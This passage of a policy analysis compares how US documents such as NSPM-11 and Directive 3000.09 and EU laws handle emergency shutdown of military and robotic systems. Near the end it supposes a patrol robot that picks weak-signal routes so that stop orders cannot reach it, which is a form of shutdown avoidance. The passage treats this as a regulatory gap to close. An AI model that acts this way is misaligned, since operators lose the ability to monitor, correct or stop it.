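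Perez's proposal also conflicts with NSPM-11. A company could carry out an emergency order at its data centre only if it could turn the system off, and the memorandum is meant to take that ability away from companies that supply the military. The government could avoid the conflict by holding the shutdown controls itself. CSIS recommends that the government own the software that coordinates military drones, partly to protect that software from the decisions of company executives.

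### No mention of self-preservation

Neither the American texts nor the two EU laws mention self-preservation by a machine. Directive 3000.09 comes closest. It requires anti-tamper mechanisms, testing to verify that a weapon is "resilient and survivable in contested cyberspace", and monitoring to ensure it continues to resist interference by unauthorised people. These are forms of engineered self-protection, but the directive doesn't specify what should happen if they block or delay an authorised person's order. It also sets no time limit for deactivation, so a robot that finished its dash to a wall before switching off might still comply.

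The Machinery Regulation addresses this conflict implicitly by requiring an emergency stop to be as quick as safety allows. A manufacturer could justify a delay that kept the robot from falling on someone, but not a delay just because the robot is expensive.

These rules are harder to apply to a robot that avoids stop orders before they are sent. If the patrol robot chooses routes where its radio signal is weak, its operator still has a stop button and clear instructions for using it, as the directive requires of weapons. The EU's supervisory function would address the problem if the robot had to halt whenever it lost the signal. NSPM-11's definition of controllability could also cover it, because an operator who can't reach the robot can't monitor or correct it. But an inspector would have to check the robot's routes as well as its stop button.
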